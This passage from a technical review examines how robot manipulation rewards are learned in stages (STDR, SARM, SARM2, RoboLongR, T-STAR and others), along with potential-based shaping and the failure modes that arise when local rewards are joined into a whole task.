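REDS estimates the stage from video. In *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025) write a short description of each stage, such as "a robot arm picking up the white leg", and train a network to match recent images to the right description. While a robot practises, REDS picks the description that best matches the recent images and computes a reward for that stage. The main training objective is a distance between rewards that ignores scale and potential-based shaping. For a reward that depends only on the state, this reduces to maximising the correlation between the reward and the stage number. A second objective makes the reward rise within each stage. In one test,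 a real robot arm had to pick up a tabletop, push it into a corner, pick up a table leg, insert it and screw it in. After 150 practice episodes with REDS, the average number of completed stages rose from 1.10 to 2.45, so the robot typically got no further than picking up the leg. With DrS it rose only from 1.05 to 1.10, but the researchers had trained the DrS reward without the practice in the environment that it normally relies on.

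### STDR: stages from a vision-language model

Stage-Transition Dense Reward (STDR) has all four parts and needs no stage labels from people. In *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collect 30 demonstrations of each task. They give Qwen3, a vision-language model, a description of the task and frames sampled evenly from a video, and the model returns the first and last frame of each stage. If the stages are out of order or leave gaps, they discard the answer and may ask again. The model may find four stages in one video and five in another, so they fix the number of stages, $K$, at a typical value for the task.

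A recurrent network then learns to predict the stage $k$, numbered from 0 to $K-1$, from a short window of images. A second network predicts $p$, the completed share of the stage. Its target is the share of the stage's time that has elapsed, so a frame a quarter of the way through has a target of 0.25. Additional training terms penalise predictions that fall during a successful demonstration or change when the image is slightly altered. Training also includes video clips played backwards as examples of lost progress.

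Until the environment reports success, when the reward becomes 1, the reward is

$$R=\frac kK+\frac pK.$$

Suppose the cup task has four stages: reaching, grasping, carrying and placing. A robot halfway through carrying has $k=2$ and $p=0.5$, so its reward is 0.625. The end of one stage has the same reward as the beginning of the next, so the reward does not jump if both networks are right. If the classifier switches to the next stage too early and $p$ does not change, the robot receives an extra 0.25.

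Such errors are dangerous in reinforcement learning because training reinforces whatever behaviour produced the undeserved reward. The first of STDR's three safeguards is an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. A large reconstruction error suggests that the images are unfamiliar, so STDR resets the stage to 0.

The second safeguard measures the distance $d$ between the current image and the expert's images, using the progress network's internal features. As $d$ grows, STDR relies less on the network's prediction and more on the progress recorded for the most similar expert images. If $d$ exceeds a threshold, STDR sets $p$ to 0. In the printed formula, the weight on the network's prediction is $1/(1+e^{\kappa d})$ with $\kappa$ positive. This weight is never more than one half, so the recorded progress counts at least as much as the prediction even when $d =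 0$. The third safeguard, used only for tasks that require grasping, is a separate classifier that must confirm a stable grasp before the stage can advance.

Because of the reset, the robot's reward can fall from 0.625 to 0.25 or less if it carries the cup in a way that the expert never did, even though the cup is on its way to the shelf.

#### Results on 14 tasks

Yang and colleagues trained policies from scratch on 14 simulated tasks from three benchmarks. STDR outperformed VIP and LIV, two rewards based on similarity to a goal image, on all 14 tasks. On several difficult tasks it matched or beat a hand-written reward, although that reward had access to the simulator's exact state. The table shows success rates on the three tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark.

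| Method | Pull a cube | Push a cube | Pick up a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| STDR | 0.959 | 0.943 | 0.632 |
| Hand-written reward | 0.955 | 0.931 | 0.961 |
| Reward for success only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| LIV | 0.051 | 0.034 | 0.000 |
| VIP | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Imitation without practice | 0.120 | 0.129 | 0.060 |

STDR matches the hand-written reward at pulling and pushing but falls well short of it at picking up, which has the clearest stages of the three. Yang and colleagues take the last row as evidence that STDR uses data more efficiently. However, although the imitation policy learned from the same demonstrations, only the STDR policies also practiced in the environment, and they did so extensively. The tests also did not include another reward with stages, such as REDS, so they show an advantage over goal images but not over the methods most similar to STDR.

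Two ablations tested the structure of the reward on opening a window and pressing a button. Removing the progress estimate made learning slower and less consistent between runs. Replacing the stages with a single progress estimate for the whole task lowered the final success rate. This second result supports dividing tasks into stages, but two short tasks with four runs each are limited evidence about long tasks.

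Removing the grasp check on two other tasks made the stage advance too early, and the robot often moved off with an empty gripper or dropped the object. Yang and colleagues did not test the two safeguards against unfamiliar images separately.

The real-robot experiment only scored recordings of an arm and did not train a policy. After learning from ten videos per task, STDR gave steadily rising rewards to five new successful videos and low rewards to failures such as dropping an object. VIP and LIV kept rewarding the failures. STDR is less suitable for tasks whose stages can come in different orders, because its reward assumes a fixed sequence.

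### SARM: progress when demonstrations differ in length

STDR gives every stage an equal share of the reward, while SARM, a reward model for long tasks such as folding a T-shirt, bases each share on the stage's typical duration. For SARM, Chen and colleagues listed the stages of the task, and annotators marked where each one began and ended in every video. The group discarded videos in which a stage was missing and excluded those with serious mistakes from training. They labelled 500 demonstrations with five stages and a different 200 with eight.

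The reason for this effort is that elapsed time is an inconsistent measure of progress. A crumpled shirt can take much longer to flatten than a neat one, so the same flattened shirt might get a progress label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. SARM first computes the average share of time that each stage takes:

$$\bar\alpha_k=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{L_{i,k}}{T_i},$$

where $M$ is the number of demonstrations, $T_i$ is the length of demonstration $i$, and $L_{i,k}$ is the length of stage $k$ in it. A frame that is a fraction $\tau$ of the way through stage $k$ gets the label

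$$y=\sum_{j<k}\bar\alpha_j+\bar\alpha_k\,\tau.$$

In the five-stage data, grabbing the shirt takes 5% of the time on average, moving it to the centre 5%, flattening it 25%, folding it 55% and putting it away 10%. A shirt that has just become flat therefore gets 0.35 in every demonstration, whether flattening took ten seconds or a minute. STDR gives each stage an equal share, so the same shirt would get 0.6, but neither number measures how much the expert valued a flat shirt.

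To test the score, Chen and colleagues recorded 36 attempts by a robot, a third of them successful, a third partly successful and a third failed. SARM classified 35 correctly. ReWiND, which estimates progress without stages, classified 27 correctly. The figures for REDS are inconsistent, since the breakdown by category adds up to 27 correct but the overall score corresponds to 21. SARM's training includes reversed video, an idea it takes from ReWiND and shares with STDR. Without reversed video, SARM classified only 30 correctly because it scored attempts that went wrong too highly.

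#### Choosing which demonstrations to copy

SARM's score is mainly used to improve behaviour cloning. A large collection of demonstrations contains hesitations and clumsy movements, which cloning copies. For each stretch of 25 actions, Chen and colleagues compute the change in predicted progress, $\hat r=y_{t+25}-y_t$. In training, stretches that lose progress have a weight of 0, those that gain more than 0.01 have a weight of 1, and those with smaller gains have weights in between, depending on how they compare with the average. At 30 frames per second, a steady gain of 0.01 per stretch would complete the task in about 83 seconds, a pace that only about 5% of the demonstrations reached.

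The group then adapted π0, a pretrained robot policy, to fold T-shirts. The table shows the number of successes in 12 trials after 40,000 training steps.

| Training data | Starting with a flat shirt | Starting with a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 hours, equal weights | 1 | 0 |
| 20 hours of demonstrations under two minutes, equal weights | 7 | 0 |
| All 200 hours, weighted by ReWiND | 6 | 3 |
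| All 200 hours, weighted by SARM | 10 | 8 |

Leaving out slow demonstrations produced much of the improvement on flat shirts, but none on crumpled ones. The comparison with ReWiND is more informative about stages because both policies learned from the same recordings with the same weighting rule. However, SARM had more consistent progress labels as well as a stage classifier, and a difference of four or five successes is rather uncertain with 12 trials.

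### SARM2: shared actions in place of task-specific stages

SARM needs new stage labels for every task. In its successor, *SARM2*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) replace these labels with 21 basic actions that occur in many tasks, such as picking up, folding, sweeping and pouring. They found that these actions account for more than 90% of the time in 200 hours of recordings of 100 tasks. They trained one classifier on 66 hours of labelled segments and used it for all their test tasks.

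The label for a basic action does not show how far a task has progressed. When a robot clears eight plates from a table, the correct label for picking up the first plate is the same as for the last. SARM2 therefore uses a second network to estimate progress through the whole task. This network contains ten small "expert" networks, two of which are active at a time, and the predicted action determines the rule for choosing them. The idea is that folding and pouring require different ways of judging progress.

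The target for this network is minus the share of time remaining. For frame $t$ of a demonstration of length $T$,

$$-\frac{T-t}{T}=\frac tT-1,$$

which is elapsed time with 1 subtracted. The inconsistency that SARM's labels removed therefore returns, since a flattened shirt has a different target in a slow demonstration than in a fast one. Chen and colleagues chose this target because they found it easier to adapt to robot attempts of varying length.

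On new demonstrations of ten tasks, SARM2 had a mean squared error of 0.020, compared with 0.036 for ReWiND. This is a 44% reduction, whereas the abstract gives 80%. The reduction on the five more familiar tasks was 77%. The ablations suggest that recognising actions helps. The error was 0.034 with expert networks but no action classifier, and 0.026 with the classifier and one shared rule for choosing experts. The classifier was right 85% of the time overall, but only 71% when the robot was setting a table and 58% when it was putting away an umbrella.

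Chen and colleagues used SARM2 to train robots through practice, and the number of successes rose. A robot starts with a pretrained policy and first learns from demonstrations that SARM2 has scored. It then makes about 100 attempts per round and uses the scores of those attempts to learn corrections to its actions.

| Training | Shorts, flat (of 12) | Shorts, crumpled (of 12) | Cleaning a whiteboard (of 20) |
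|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| SARM2 reward, demonstrations only | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| Then three rounds with a reward for success only | 7 | 2 | 11 |
| Then three rounds with SARM2 | 12 | 8 | 18 |

Rewarding only success made the robot worse at folding crumpled shorts, a task in which it may work for several minutes before learning whether it succeeded. SARM2 helped, but its score often barely changed or was noisy during the first attempts to flatten the cloth, because many crumpled shapes look about equally far from flat.

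The system still needs people to judge some of the robot's behaviour. Before the practice rounds, annotators spent two to three hours per task labelling about 100 attempts by the initial policy, marking each segment as fast progress, slow progress, an adjustment or a mistake. In some whiteboard attempts, the robot held the stand by its lower bar, so the board tilted with every stroke. The annotators gave these segments no reward even though the board was getting cleaner, and the trained policy stopped using that grip. The grip never appeared in the demonstrations, so the final reward contains a preference that came directly from the annotators. Labelling of this kind is further from inverse reinforcement learning than fitting progress to an expert's video.

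### RoboLongR: remembering what has been done

A classifier that receives only recent images can misjudge a robot's progress on a task because those images may not show what happened earlier. For example, closing an empty drawer looks almost the same as closing one after putting an object inside. *RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving the reward model a memory of the whole episode. The model processes up to 100 frames at a time, and a recurrent network carries information forward from earlier frames.

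Training on successful demonstrations does little to teach a network to use such a memory, because they rarely show a step that comes too early. RoboLongR creates examples of this by swapping neighbouring segments, so that "open, place, close" becomes "open, close, place". The progress targets are unchanged up to the first displaced segment and zero from there on. Nobody has to label these segments. They have equal lengths in the first round of training, and in the second round their boundaries fall where the rate of predicted progress changes most sharply. The system does use meaningful stage labels to combine parts of different demonstrations and to guide the policy.

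The reward model doesn't take either kind of label as input. In this respect RoboLongR learns one global reward on an augmented state, much like the reward for being at Home after drinking, except that the network has to learn what to remember. Exchanging segments can also teach the network to treat a valid order as wrong. If every demonstrator puts down the fork before the knife, a training example with the opposite order gets a target of zero, even though the table ends up correctly set.

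RoboLongR also corrects its reward while the policy practises. It flags any failed attempt in which the score rose above 0.65. After three flagged attempts in a row on the same task, it trains the score towards zero at every step of all three. This can remove an error that the policy has begun to exploit, but it can also lower the score for opening the drawer correctly, because the final failure does not show which step went wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that giving a reward at every step can encourage the policy to delay finishing.

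The researchers trained the reward model on 88 simulated tasks and 4,000 other robot recordings, then tested it on 18 different simulated tasks. Behaviour cloning from 20 demonstrations per task succeeded 7.8% of the time. Practice raised this to 22.6% with ReWiND's rewards and 31.8% with RoboLongR's. RoboLongR's lead was 14.2 percentage points on tasks with a strict order, such as storing an item in a drawer, and 4.2 on tasks with a flexible order, such as setting a table. This is consistent with sensitivity to order being what helps, though the two groups of tasks also differ in other ways. On four real-robot tasks, RoboLongR succeeded in 23 of 40 trials, against 10 of 40 for ReWiND.

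Removing the exchanged segments reduced success in simulation from 31.8% to 24.3%. Removing the correction of failures reduced it to 28.4%, and removing the recurrent memory reduced it to 28.9%. The memory may matter less here because the model can still compare 100 frames without it. In a separate test, RoboLongR scored correct demonstrations above reordered versions in 90% of 180 pairs, compared with 55% for ReWiND. The test favoured RoboLongR because some of the reorderings were of the same type as those in its training. Replacing a segment with the matching one from another demonstration, while keeping the order, lowered RoboLongR's average score by only 0.05, compared with 0.40 for reordering, so it did not simply penalise every edited video.

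### Who supplies the stages, and what happens when one is wrong

The systems differ in how much human work the stages require and in what a mistake does.

| System | Source of the stages | Supervision required | Effect of a wrong stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrS | Rules in the simulator | Two yes-or-no tests for opening a cabinet door | Rare in simulation; a real robot needs sensors or a person to report the stage |
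| REDS | Benchmark code or people | 50 labelled demonstrations per simulated task, 300 for furniture | The robot receives the reward for another stage |
| STDR | Vision-language model | 30 demonstrations per task without manual labels | The reward shifts by about $1/K$ for each stage of error |
| SARM | People | 700 labelled demonstrations for T-shirts | Some recorded actions have the wrong weight in training |
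| SARM2 | People, once for many tasks | 66 hours of labelled segments, then 2–3 hours per task | The progress network may use unsuitable experts |
| RoboLongR | Changes in predicted progress | No manual labels for reordering, but some for other parts of training | A poor boundary produces a misleading training example |

Defining stages can take little work when a simulator is available. In DrS, two tests replaced a hand-written reward of more than 100 lines of code. A vision-language model makes it almost as easy to define stages for video, but Yang and colleagues do not report how often Qwen3's boundaries agree with a person's. They argue that exact boundaries are unnecessary because the stage classifier learns the general order from many imperfect labels. This is plausible when a boundary is a few frames off, but having many labels would not help if Qwen3 consistently missed a stage.

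The harm from a wrong stage estimate depends on how the system uses the reward. SARM mainly scores existing recordings, so a mistake changes the weight of about a second of data, and training cannot produce more data like it. When a robot practises with the reward, as with STDR, the same mistake can spread. For example, a policy that moves an empty gripper towards the shelf receives the reward for carrying and learns to repeat the movement.

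REDS guards against this by favouring earlier stages when two descriptions match the images about equally well. It also labels imperfect attempts automatically, treating an attempt as stuck in the current stage if the match with that stage falls below a threshold. The threshold is the 75th percentile of the scores for the expert's own frames, so, taken literally, three quarters of those frames would fall below it. In the furniture experiment, the researchers corrected by hand some stages that had been wrongly marked as failed.

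STDR's resets and RoboLongR's corrections are similarly more likely to underestimate progress than to overestimate it. This reduces the reward for false success, but it also discourages good behaviour that the demonstrations do not contain. A robot that drops the cup and finds its own way to pick it up again may receive almost no reward for the recovery.

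## What goes wrong when local rewards are joined into a whole task?

A policy can score well on every local reward and still do the whole task badly. Suppose the robot can grasp the cup in two ways. A quick grasp takes 2 steps but leaves the cup at an awkward angle, so placing it takes another 10. A careful grasp takes 4 steps, and placing then takes 3. If the local reward for grasping subtracts 1 for every step until the cup is in the gripper, the quick grasp scores higher, although the whole task then takes 12 steps instead of 7.

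### Short-sighted handovers

Thomas Dietterich gives a similar example in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000). A robot starts in the left of two rooms and must reach a goal in the right one. Two doors connect the rooms, and each move earns a reward of −1. If the first stage ends when the robot reaches either door, the robot takes the nearer one, even where the other door is on a shorter route to the goal. Dietterich calls this policy recursively optimal, because each stage is optimal by itself. A hierarchically optimal policy is the best policy for the whole task that the division into stages allows.

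Adding a reward at the end of the first stage for the value of its end state in the rest of the task fixes this. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one, so end rewards of −2 and −6 make the locally best policy the best overall. For the cup, an end reward of −10 brings the quick grasp's total to −12, and one of −3 brings the careful grasp's total to −7, so the careful grasp scores higher.

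These values depend on how well the robot performs the next stage. If practice cut placing after a quick grasp from 10 steps to 4, the quick grasp would become the better choice, with a total of 6 steps against 7 for the other grasp. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guessed end values, solves the stages, updates the values and repeats. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but it may take as long as solving the whole task at once. Windowed SWIRL learns one value function for all the stages, so value from later stages carries back to earlier ones. In his experiments, Dietterich gave successful end states a reward of 0 and all other end states a fixed penalty, such as −100. This would teach the robot not to drop the cup, but it would not distinguish the two grasps.

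### End states from which the next stage cannot start

An awkward grasp may make placing impossible. When researchers train each stage's policy separately, one stage may end in states that the next policy was not trained on. *LodeStar* (2025) calls this a "hand-off" failure. Recent robot models that turn camera images and instructions into actions have the same problem. *Long-VLA* (2025) found that such a model did worse on subtasks performed directly after others than on the same subtasks in isolation.

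One remedy is to train each policy from the states in which the previous one ends. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) runs each trained policy repeatedly in a simulator, saves the full state at every success, and starts the next policy's training from randomly chosen saved states. But according to Lee, Lim and colleagues in *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (2021), a policy that must handle more starting states tends to produce more varied end states, so the next policy must handle even more. For instance, a robot assembling a table may push the remaining legs around while it attaches the first.

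Their method, T-STAR, therefore also trains each stage to end where the next can begin. A discriminator $D_{i+1}$ learns to score states from which policy $i+1$ has succeeded higher than states in which policy $i$ ends. When stage $i$ succeeds, its policy receives an extra reward proportional to $D_{i+1}(s)$, where $s$ is the final state. Training alternates between the policies and the discriminators.

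Lee and colleagues tested T-STAR on simulated furniture assembly. Each piece of furniture was assembled in four stages, with 200 demonstrations per stage. Every method in the table used 200 million steps of practice in total. Progress is the average share of the four stages completed.

| Method | Table: progress | Table: finished | Chair: progress | Chair: finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for the whole task | 0.21 | – | 0.22 | – |
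| Stage policies trained on earlier end states | 0.63 | 59% | 0.77 | 0% |
| T-STAR | 0.90 | 87% | 0.89 | 56% |

The last two rows differ mainly in the reward for good end states, so comparing them isolates the effect of this remedy fairly well. One pair of figures is inconsistent, though, because a method that never finishes the chair cannot average more than 0.75. The robot's arm also returned to a fixed pose after each stage, which removed part of the mismatch in advance.

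T-STAR might not solve the two-grasp problem. Its discriminator learns whether the next stage has succeeded from similar states, but not how long that stage took. If the robot can place the cup after either grasp, both end states may earn about the same reward, even though placing takes 10 steps after one grasp and 3 after the other. Only an estimate of later value reflects that difference.

### Stopping just short of the end

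A reward for progress can give the robot an incentive never to finish. Suppose the robot receives 0.9 at every step while the cup is almost on the shelf, and receives 1 for completing the task, which ends the episode. With $\gamma=0.99$, waiting forever has a return of $0.9/(1-0.99)=90$, while finishing has a return of 1.

RoboLongR comes close to this case because it uses its progress score directly as the reward at each step, with the same discount factor and no bonus for success. Its 500-step limit on episodes lowers the value of waiting at a score of 0.9 only to 89.4, so the incentive to delay that Chen and colleagues acknowledge can be strong.

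A completion bonus above 90 would make finishing worthwhile in this example. Continuing the episode after completion, with a reward of 1 at every later step, would also work because it would make finishing worth 100.

Rewards inferred by adversarial imitation can have the same fault. Some versions of GAIL use $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward, which is never negative. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while a learner goes back to state 1 once before finishing. The best discriminator against this learner gives $D=1/2$ for the step from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the step to the goal, and 0 for the step back, so the rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At $\gamma=0.99$, the expert's path earns 1.78 and the learner's detour earns 2.44. Moving between the first two states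 forever would earn about 35 under these rewards.

The form $\log D$ has the opposite fault. It is never positive, so a policy can gain by ending the episode early, even by failing. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two effects survival bias and termination bias. Kostrikov and colleagues correct them by treating the end of an episode as a state with its own learned reward, which the learner keeps receiving after the last step. The discriminator can then learn from the demonstrations whether the expert tends to reach the end.

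Joining local rewards can also cause this problem. In an episode of fixed length, adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change which policy is best, so demonstrations from such episodes cannot determine the constant. But if $r_1$ applies until a switch and the policy controls when to switch, adding a positive constant to $r_1$ alone rewards the policy for staying in the first stage.

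The quadratic rewards in windowed SWIRL could cause such a delay. Suppose the penalty at each step in both stages is the squared distance to the next subgoal, in centimetres. A robot is just outside the first subgoal region, 1 cm from its centre, with 100 steps left. If it waits there, its total penalty is 100. If it enters the region and then approaches the next subgoal, 20 cm away, at 1 cm per step, its total penalty is $19^2+18^2+\dots+1^2=2{,}470$. Windowed SWIRL still completed its tasks, so this incentive evidently did not decide the outcome there. Hierarchical inverse reinforcement learning adds constants for completed stages, which could offset the incentive to wait.

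### Paying for changes in progress

Rewarding movement towards the goal, instead of being near it, can also fail. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes Randløv and Alstrøm's experiment with a simulated bicycle. The agent received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

Potential-based shaping prevents this. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the potential function $\Phi$. To see why, add up the extra rewards over an episode of $T$ steps:

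$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential of every terminal state is zero, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the robot did. The same holds for an episode that never ends, provided that $\gamma<1$ and $\Phi$ is bounded, because $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ then shrinks to zero. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount.

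Suppose the state where the robot has the cup almost on the shelf has a potential of 0.9, and completing the task gives a reward of 1. Finishing now gives a shaped reward of $1+0-0.9=0.1$. Waiting gives $0.99\times0.9-0.9=-0.009$ per step, or a discounted total of −0.9 if the robot waits forever. Finishing is better by 1, as it would be without shaping.

Without a task reward, finishing and waiting would both be worth −0.9. More generally, shaping used alone over an infinite horizon gives every policy the value $-\Phi(s_0)$, so all policies are tied under the complete objective. A learner may still improve for a while, for example if it looks only a few steps ahead.

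Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any extra reward for transitions that does not have this form can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment.

#### Progress rewards in practice

Recent robot systems use several versions of this idea, and how they handle the last step affects what they reward. *Event2Reward* (2026) adds the discounted change in predicted progress to the environment's own reward and sets the potential of terminal states to zero, as the theorem requires. *AtomicRL* (2026) omits the shaping reward on the last step. The discounted shaping rewards then sum to $\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})-\Phi(s_0)$, which leaves a bonus for high progress just before the end. A robot that ended the episode by dropping the cup near the shelf would keep that bonus.

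*Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid robot climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb, rewards each step with the change in progress, $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, and omits the discount factor that exact shaping applies to $\Phi(s')$. If the learner discounts later rewards, this equals exact shaping plus a reward of $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$ at every step. At $\gamma=0.99$, a robot that stays at a progress of 0.9 gets an extra 0.009 per step, whereas rewarding progress itself would give 0.9. Over an infinite horizon, the discounted incentive to wait totals 0.9 instead of 90, so a modest reward for completion outweighs it.

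*Tev* (2026), a system for training AI agents on long tasks, deliberately departs from the theorem. It keeps the progress reached at the end of an attempt in the total reward, so that an attempt that nearly succeeded ranks above one that achieved little. Any successful attempt still scores higher than any failed one. The reward for the final state determines this ranking, and the intermediate changes in progress only spread that reward over the attempt.

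Tasks with stages need one potential for the whole sequence. Suppose each stage has its own progress score from 0 to 1, and the score resets without penalty when the stage changes. A robot can then earn the grasping reward again and again by dropping the cup and picking it back up. If it earns one point every ten steps and $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted total is about ten points. *AtomicRL* combines the stage number and the progress within the stage into one potential. If dropping the cup lowers that potential to its earlier value, the robot loses what it gained from the grasp.

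Klassen explains an example by Ng and colleagues that has the same structure. A robot on a grid must collect four numbered flags in order and then reach the goal. The state records the number $n$ of flags collected, and the potential is $-(5-n-0.5)t/5$, where $t$ is an estimated number of steps to the goal. Each flag therefore raises the potential by $t/5$. The most helpful potential would be the optimal long-run value, which would also reflect the difference between a quick grasp and a careful one, while a progress score based on elapsed time or completed stages might not.

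### Misplaced and misread switches

If the boundary between two stages is in the wrong place, a local reward is fitted partly to data from another stage. For example, the expert carries the cup with the gripper closed for 40 steps and then keeps the gripper open for 10, and the only feature is again whether the gripper is closed. If the boundary comes 5 steps early, the releasing segment contains 5 closed steps and 10 open ones. The soft-optimal policy under the reward fitted to that segment keeps the gripper closed in a third of its steps, although it should be open in all of them. If the boundary comes 5 steps late, the carrying policy has the gripper open in a ninth of its steps.

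An error of the same length therefore harms the shorter stage more. In this example, the early boundary is still better than none, because a single reward kept the gripper closed in 80% of the releasing steps.

Misreading the stage while the robot practises gives the policy the reward for the wrong stage, even if every local reward is correct for its own stage. For example, STDR without its grasp check rewarded an empty gripper for carrying. Yang and colleagues call this "stage leakage".

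In windowed SWIRL, a subgoal recorded as reached stays that way, so a brief misreading can't return the robot to an earlier reward. But if the robot drops the cup after grasping it, it is still rewarded for moving to the shelf and not directly rewarded for picking the cup up again. Allowing the stage estimate to go back solves this problem, but it sometimes withdraws the reward for good behaviour that looks unfamiliar.

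A careless definition of when a stage ends can also make the whole task impossible. Dietterich gives an example with the same two rooms, but now the robot can also move back to the left. Suppose the second stage counts as complete if the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the right-hand room. From most cells in that room, a door is closer than the goal, so the locally best policy is to leave. The first stage then sends the robot back into the right-hand room, and this continues forever. Counting only the goal as success fixes this case, but Dietterich warns that such mistakes can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

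### Stages that repeat or change order

A fixed sequence of local rewards fails when the stages have more than one valid order. Suppose a robot has to put a cup and a spoon into a drawer. It must open the drawer first and close it last, but the order of the two objects doesn't matter. If the sequence requires the cup before the spoon, a robot that starts with the spoon has made progress, but its reward is still the one for moving the cup. Worse, if it has to restart the sequence, it may learn to take the spoon out again.

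Recording which steps are complete, instead of a position in a list, solves this problem. A fixed sequence needs five records, and allowing the two objects in either order adds only one more, for the case in which only the spoon is in the drawer. But if the steps can come in any order, the number of records doubles with each additional step, so a long list of independent steps requires a very large number of records.

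When a task repeats a step, the robot needs to remember how many times it has done that step. If it has to wipe a table three times, its arm is in the same position at the start of each stroke, and a record that wiping has happened does not show how many strokes are finished. But if the aim is a clean table, a reward based on how much dirt remains is better than a count, because it also applies when the table needs a fourth stroke. In that case, a single reward with the right feature is safer than a sequence of local ones.

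### Less data for each reward

Splitting a reward also splits the data. Suppose that the weight on one feature, such as jerky movement, has a true value $\theta_k$ in each of $K$ equally long stages. There are $N$ independent observations, and each measures the weight in its own stage with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $D^2$ be the mean squared difference between the true weights and their average. The mean squared error over the stages is then

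$$\underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{N}+D^2}_{\text{one shared weight}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{K\sigma^2}{N}}_{\text{separate weights}}.$$

A single weight shared across stages averages out the differences between them, while separate weights are noisier because each is estimated from less data. Using separate weights reduces the error only if $D^2>(K-1)\sigma^2/N$, where $D$ is the typical difference between a stage's true weight and the average across stages, $K$ is the number of stages, $N$ is the total number of observations and $\sigma$ is the noise level. With five stages, 500 observations and $\sigma=1$, $D$ must exceed about 0.09. With 50 observations, the threshold rises to 0.28.

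For short stages, the error increases by more than this average. In SARM's T-shirt demonstrations, grabbing the shirt takes 5% of the time, so an estimate from that stage alone has a standard error about 4.5 times as large as one from all the data. However, successive steps of a demonstration are not independent. If most of the noise comes from differences between whole demonstrations, splitting increases the error less than the formula implies, because each stage still appears in every demonstration.

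An analyst does not have to choose between the two extremes. One can start from the shared estimate and move each stage's weight a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards its separate estimate. Writing $B=(K-1)\sigma^2/N$ for the additional noise from splitting, the error becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}+(1-\lambda)^2D^2+\lambda^2B.$$

The best fraction is $\lambda=D^2/(D^2+B)$, which reduces the last two terms to $D^2B/(D^2+B)$. This is less than both $D^2$ and $B$ when both are nonzero. For instance, if mixing and noise would do equal harm, partial sharing halves that harm. In practice the analyst has to estimate $D^2$, so some of this gain may disappear.

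Neural networks can share data in a similar way. Yang and colleagues train one progress network for all of STDR's stages and give it the current stage as an input, which determines how the network scales and shifts its visual features. In a layer with 100 features, only 200 numbers are specific to each stage, so data from every stage can train the rest of the network. Some interference between stages may return, and Yang and colleagues did not compare the shared network with separate ones.

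A local reward or policy can also draw on data from other tasks that include the same stage. This works best when the stage does not depend on what follows, which conflicts with the remedy for short-sighted handovers. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) notes that a policy that always leaves a room by the nearest exit is easier to reuse than one that chooses the exit according to the destination. Dietterich's framework lets the designer compromise by giving a stage only the facts about the later task that matter to it. A robot could then learn one grasping stage for many tasks, with the shelf's height as an additional input.

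## Does splitting the reward explain the gains?

Methods with local rewards often outperform methods with a single reward, but most of them also change other things. CSIRL, for instance, gave its learner nearby targets as well as new rewards. It was far ahead in simulated driving but only matched IQ-Learn in AntUMaze. The comparisons for SARM and STDR held more constant but covered very few tasks.

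### What a fair test needs

To measure the effect of splitting the reward, an experiment should change only the reward. Both versions need the same demonstrations, type of policy, amount of practice and starting states. They also need the same information about stages, which experiments often fail to provide. A local reward depends on a signal that indicates the current stage. If the policy also receives that signal, it has a memory that a policy with a global reward usually lacks. In the parking test with hidden velocity, finding subgoals and tracking progress accounted for nearly all of the improvement. If the policy does not receive the signal, the same action in the same observed state can earn different rewards, which makes learning harder.

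A good test would therefore give both policies the current stage but let only the local reward depend on it. If the global reward also depended on the stage, it could represent any set of local rewards, as the augmented-state equivalence shows, and the test would only compare ways of fitting them.

Many methods also train a separate policy for each stage, which helped a great deal in the gauze experiment even though no reward was used. Separating the effect of splitting the policy from the effect of splitting the reward requires four conditions, with one policy or several and one reward or several.

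### GORDON: a reward and a policy for each stage

*GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) learns rewards from 25 demonstrations of each long task, recorded in a simulator without action labels. It turns each frame into a graph whose nodes are objects, with their types and positions, and whose edges hold the distances between them. The graph leaves out the robot so that the reward depends on what happens to the objects, and objects that have moved count double. The object data come directly from the simulator, which is easier than detecting objects in real video.

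A neural network then compresses each graph into a vector $z$. Training encourages frames from the same point of the task to have similar vectors in all demonstrations, even if some demonstrators are slower. With $z_g$ as the average vector of the final frames, the reward for the full task is

$$r_t=-\lVert z_t-z_g\rVert+5\,\mathbb 1[p_t\ge\tau],$$

where $p_t$ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the task is complete and $\tau$ is a threshold. The robot earns more as the objects approach their final arrangement, and it earns a bonus for completion.

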